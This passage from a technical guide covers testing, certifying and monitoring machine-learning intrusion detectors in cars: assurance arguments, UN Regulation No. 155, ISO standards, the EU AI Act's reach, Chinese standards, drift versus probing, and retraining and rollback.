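Requiring a pass in every row doesn't weaken the 95 per cent confidence, because a detector that is bad in one row would still have to pass that row by chance. But the requirement can reject good detectors. A detector with a true recall of 97 per cent would pass four independent rows only about 11 per cent of the time, while one with a true recall of 98.5 per cent would pass all four more than 90 per cent of the time.

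Fallbacks need tests too, and some have drawbacks that are easy to miss. If alarms go only to the log, they can no longer make the steering heavy by mistake, but they also no longer protect the driver from light steering, so something else has to cover that risk.

### The assurance argument

The release sheet shows whether the detector met its limits, but not why meeting them makes the car safe enough. An assurance argument makes that connection. It states a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that the evidence depends on, and the risk that remains even if everything in the argument is true. For the gateway detector, part of it might look like this, again with invented results:

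| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car reacts within a second to a gradual false speed | 8 misses in 336 sequences | The attacker controls only the ECU that reports road speed | Up to about 4 per cent of such sequences may pass, and a better search might find more |
| Another ECU cannot lighten the steering by replaying old speeds | The steering controller rejected replayed frames on a test bench | The authentication key stays secret | The ECU that holds the key could send false speeds itself |
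| A false alarm does not endanger the driver | One in 5,000 hours, and drivers in a trial coped with the heavier steering | The trial drivers resemble the customers | Some customers may struggle to park |

The assumptions deserve the most attention because they can fail even if nobody changes the detector. For instance, Sghaier and colleagues describe how newer cars combine functions in fewer, more powerful controllers. If a redesign sends the road speed and the wheel speeds through the same controller, an attacker who compromises it can falsify both, and the first claim no longer holds. Each assumption should therefore have a named person responsible for it who is told about such changes in time.

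Someone who didn't build the detector should also try to refute the argument, since a team can easily collect support for a claim and overlook evidence against it. A manager with authority over the whole car, not the detector's developers, should accept the remaining risk.

### UN Regulation No. 155

The main legal reason to monitor cars for attacks is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

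The manufacturer first obtains a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system, and then applies for approval of each vehicle type. The management system must include processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks. This monitoring must be continual, cover cars already on the road, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. Each vehicle type must have measures that detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring and provide data for forensic analysis.

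The manufacturer submits the outcome of its risk assessment, its protective measures, and its tests and their results as evidence. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle itself or together with the manufacturer, focusing on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer's own testing was not "appropriate and sufficient".

UN Regulation No. 155 requires detection, but its specifications set no minimum for recall or for resistance to attacks on a model, and no limit on false alarms. The specifications alone would not rule out a detector that missed 40 per cent of masquerade attacks. They also don't require a learned model.

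National authorities may have their own minimum performance levels. Before granting its first approval, each authority must share its assessment methods with the others in enough detail to show these levels. Italy's document of this kind is the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). A manufacturer should ask its authority what evidence it expects before planning the tests.

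The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* points out that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain the approval, so a manufacturer that buys a detector from a supplier still has to produce the evidence. Its contract should give it access to the training data records, the supplier's attack results and the detector's weights, which it needs to run a white-box test.

### ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800

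ISO/SAE 21434 supplied the risk-assessment method for the gateway example. UN Regulation No. 155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know, but the security vendor VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* recommends building the whole management system on the standard. ISO/SAE 21434 also requires a cybersecurity case, an assurance argument for security, before release. It prescribes no particular technology and sets no figure for how well a model must resist attack.

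ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full ISO standard. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by a model's own errors and weaknesses, and covers training data, testing, the assurance argument and measures after release. The gateway detector would arguably be covered because a wrong verdict changes the steering, while a detector that only writes to a log probably wouldn't be. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves the target figures to the developer, and following it doesn't replace an attack test because it deals mainly with unintended failures.

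### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing attacks on models. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead the model. The article sets no figures, and it doesn't apply directly to vehicles under type approval.

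The reason is that Annex I divides EU product laws into two sections. The Act applies alongside the laws in Section A. Section B includes the two main regulations on vehicle type approval (items 18 and 19 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*). Under Article 2(2), most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply to products covered by these regulations. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs also advises carmakers that only certain provisions apply directly.

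Article 15 can still affect vehicles through later vehicle legislation. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* added a paragraph to the article on automated vehicles in the European Union's vehicle safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019). When the European Commission writes detailed rules under that article about AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account. This duty is weaker than a duty to apply them, and because the article is about automated vehicles, it may never affect an intrusion detector in an ordinary car. Article 107 creates a similar duty for the general type-approval regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expected rules tailored to the car industry to follow.

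The 2026 amendments seem to have left this arrangement unchanged. The title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) names the aviation and machinery regulations among the laws it changes, but no vehicle regulation. The consolidated vehicle safety regulation of 2 August 2026 also doesn't list the new regulation among its amendments. This evidence is indirect, so a manufacturer should check the current wording of Article 2(2) before relying on the exemption. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments also delayed the high-risk duties for Annex I products by 12 months, which changes little where those duties don't apply directly.

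The new definition of "safety component" could matter more. In an earlier compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. By that test, a detector that switches the steering to a safe mode would probably count as a safety component, while one that only sends reports to analysts might not.

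### China's mandatory standard

China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity* lists its main topics as management systems, basic security measures, external connections, and communication and data security, with methods for inspection and testing. UN Regulation No. 155 influenced the standard, but SESEC warns that the two may differ technically. SESEC's summary doesn't mention intrusion detection or attacks on models, so a manufacturer should check the standard's clauses before reusing evidence prepared for Europe.

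A separate standard, GB/T 45181-2024, covers the detection of abnormal behaviour in vehicle networks, according to AutoCango's *China Releases New Vehicle Network Cybersecurity Standard for 2025* (2025). The letters "GB/T" mark it as voluntary. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list compiled with the help of language models, reports that a standards committee published a draft of a voluntary guide to the information security of automotive AI in November 2026.

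### Telling drift from an attack

After release, normal traffic gradually stops resembling the training data, a change known as drift. Alarms are too rare to reveal drift early. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a car driven an hour a day would raise one about every three years.

The manufacturer can instead count the windows that exceed a lower watch level that triggers no alarm. Suppose 1 per cent of clean windows exceed it. If an ID is sent every 10 milliseconds and the windows are 40 frames long and non-overlapping, a car produces 9,000 windows an hour, of which about 90 should exceed the level. If the average for one variant of the car rises to 180, its normal traffic has probably changed, although no driver has noticed anything. The cars need to send only these counts, not their traffic, which helps meet UNECE's requirement that monitoring respect drivers' privacy.

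New tyres are a typical harmless cause of a shift in the data. A new tyre might have 8 millimetres of tread and a worn one 2, so fitting new tyres increases the wheel's radius by about 2 per cent. The wheels then turn more slowly, and at 100 km/h the speed calculated from them is about 2 km/h too low. New firmware in another ECU can cause a larger shift. Sghaier and colleagues note that in software-defined vehicles, outside companies may upgrade ECUs and reorganise the data they exchange, so the detector's team needs to hear about these updates in advance.

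| | New tyres | New firmware | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars affected | One | All with the new version | A few with no repair or update in common |
| Start | After a workshop visit | On the day of the update | No recorded cause |
| Signals affected | Wheel-based speed, by the same percentage at all speeds | Those of the updated ECU | Often one, mainly when a false value would matter |
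| Anomaly scores | Slightly higher on every drive | A jump to a new steady level | Many just below the alarm threshold |

An attacker who knows about these checks could start an attack on the day of a firmware update. The manufacturer should therefore install the same firmware in a few of its own cars and see whether their scores shift in the same way. If they don't, the firmware probably isn't the cause. Recordings from the affected cars may be poisoned, so they should not be used for training until somebody has explained the shift.

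Probing looks different from drift. Suppose one clean window in 1,000 scores just below the alarm threshold, or about nine an hour per car. A car that produces 200 such windows in an hour, each slightly different from the last, may have an attacker on board who is searching for a message that evades detection. But an attacker can also search on a surrogate model or in a car with its mobile connection unplugged, so the absence of such bursts across the fleet doesn't show that nobody is probing.

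### Updates, retests and rollback

Any retraining or change of threshold creates a new detector that needs a new release sheet. For a threshold change, the tester can recount the false alarms from saved scores without driving again. The tester still has to rerun the attacks, because an evasion search stops as soon as it gets below the threshold, and a different threshold would change where it stops. The test should include every evasive sequence that worked on earlier versions, as well as a new search, since a retrained model may recognise the old sequences and still miss close variants.

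The manufacturer also has to notify the approval authority of any modification that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance. The authority can accept the change or require further assessment. It makes sense to agree beforehand which retraining results count as such a modification, so that an urgent fix doesn't have to wait for that decision.

A new version should first go to a small group of cars. If 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they cover 3,000 hours in three days and should raise about three false alarms at the permitted rate. Nine or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 trials, so nine would be a reasonable point to stop the rollout. The new model can also run beside the old one while the car still acts only on the old one's output, if the ECU has enough capacity for both. Only the attack tests can show whether the new version misses more attacks,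 because hardly any of the cars used in either method will be under attack.

Rollback conflicts with the rule that a car should reject any model older than one it has already accepted. The manufacturer can resolve this by reissuing the old weights under a new version number and signature, and should prepare that package before the update goes out. Rollback is of little use if somebody publishes a sequence that evades the model, because the previous model will often miss it too. A fixed rule against that sequence can protect the fleet while the developers retrain the model.

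The manufacturer must report its monitoring results, including new attacks, to the authority at least once a year and confirm that its protective measures still work. Three-year-old tests are weak evidence that a learned detector still works, so the annual report is a good occasion to attack the current version with newly published methods. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the management-system certificate.

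UN Regulation No. 155 extends the management system to cars that are no longer in production, until none of the type remains on the road. A document listed by GlobalAutoRegs contains a request to the UN working party for guidance on the legal basis of duties after production ends. Whatever the answer, a manufacturer that can't retrain its detector in 15 years' time will have to either leave an outdated one in place or switch it off. Manufacturers should therefore archive the training data and software as well as the weights.

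### Evidence from production cars

There is very little public evidence of how learned detectors perform in customers' cars. S&P Global describes an industry moving towards continuous monitoring and says AI can help to detect intrusions but must itself be secured. It names no detector in use. According to a summary of ResearchInChina's *Smart Car Information Security (Cybersecurity and Data Security) Research Report, 2025* (2025), an operations centre run by Vecentek monitors more than three million cars and counted 31 per cent more security incidents in 2024 than in 2023. These figures show that fleets are monitored on a large scale, but not whether the cars carry learned detectors, how many of the incidents were real attacks or how many attacks the centre missed.

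*Towards Practical Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that high false-positive rates significantly limit how well current detectors work in practice, and proposes better rules instead of a learned model.

Regulation does little to make detection performance public, because the yearly reports go to the approval authority and manufacturers can submit know-how in confidence. A manufacturer could publish its false alarms per 1,000 hours and the share of them that analysts investigated without helping an attacker much. Recall under attack is more sensitive, since a figure for each attack type would show an attacker which attacks the system misses most often.
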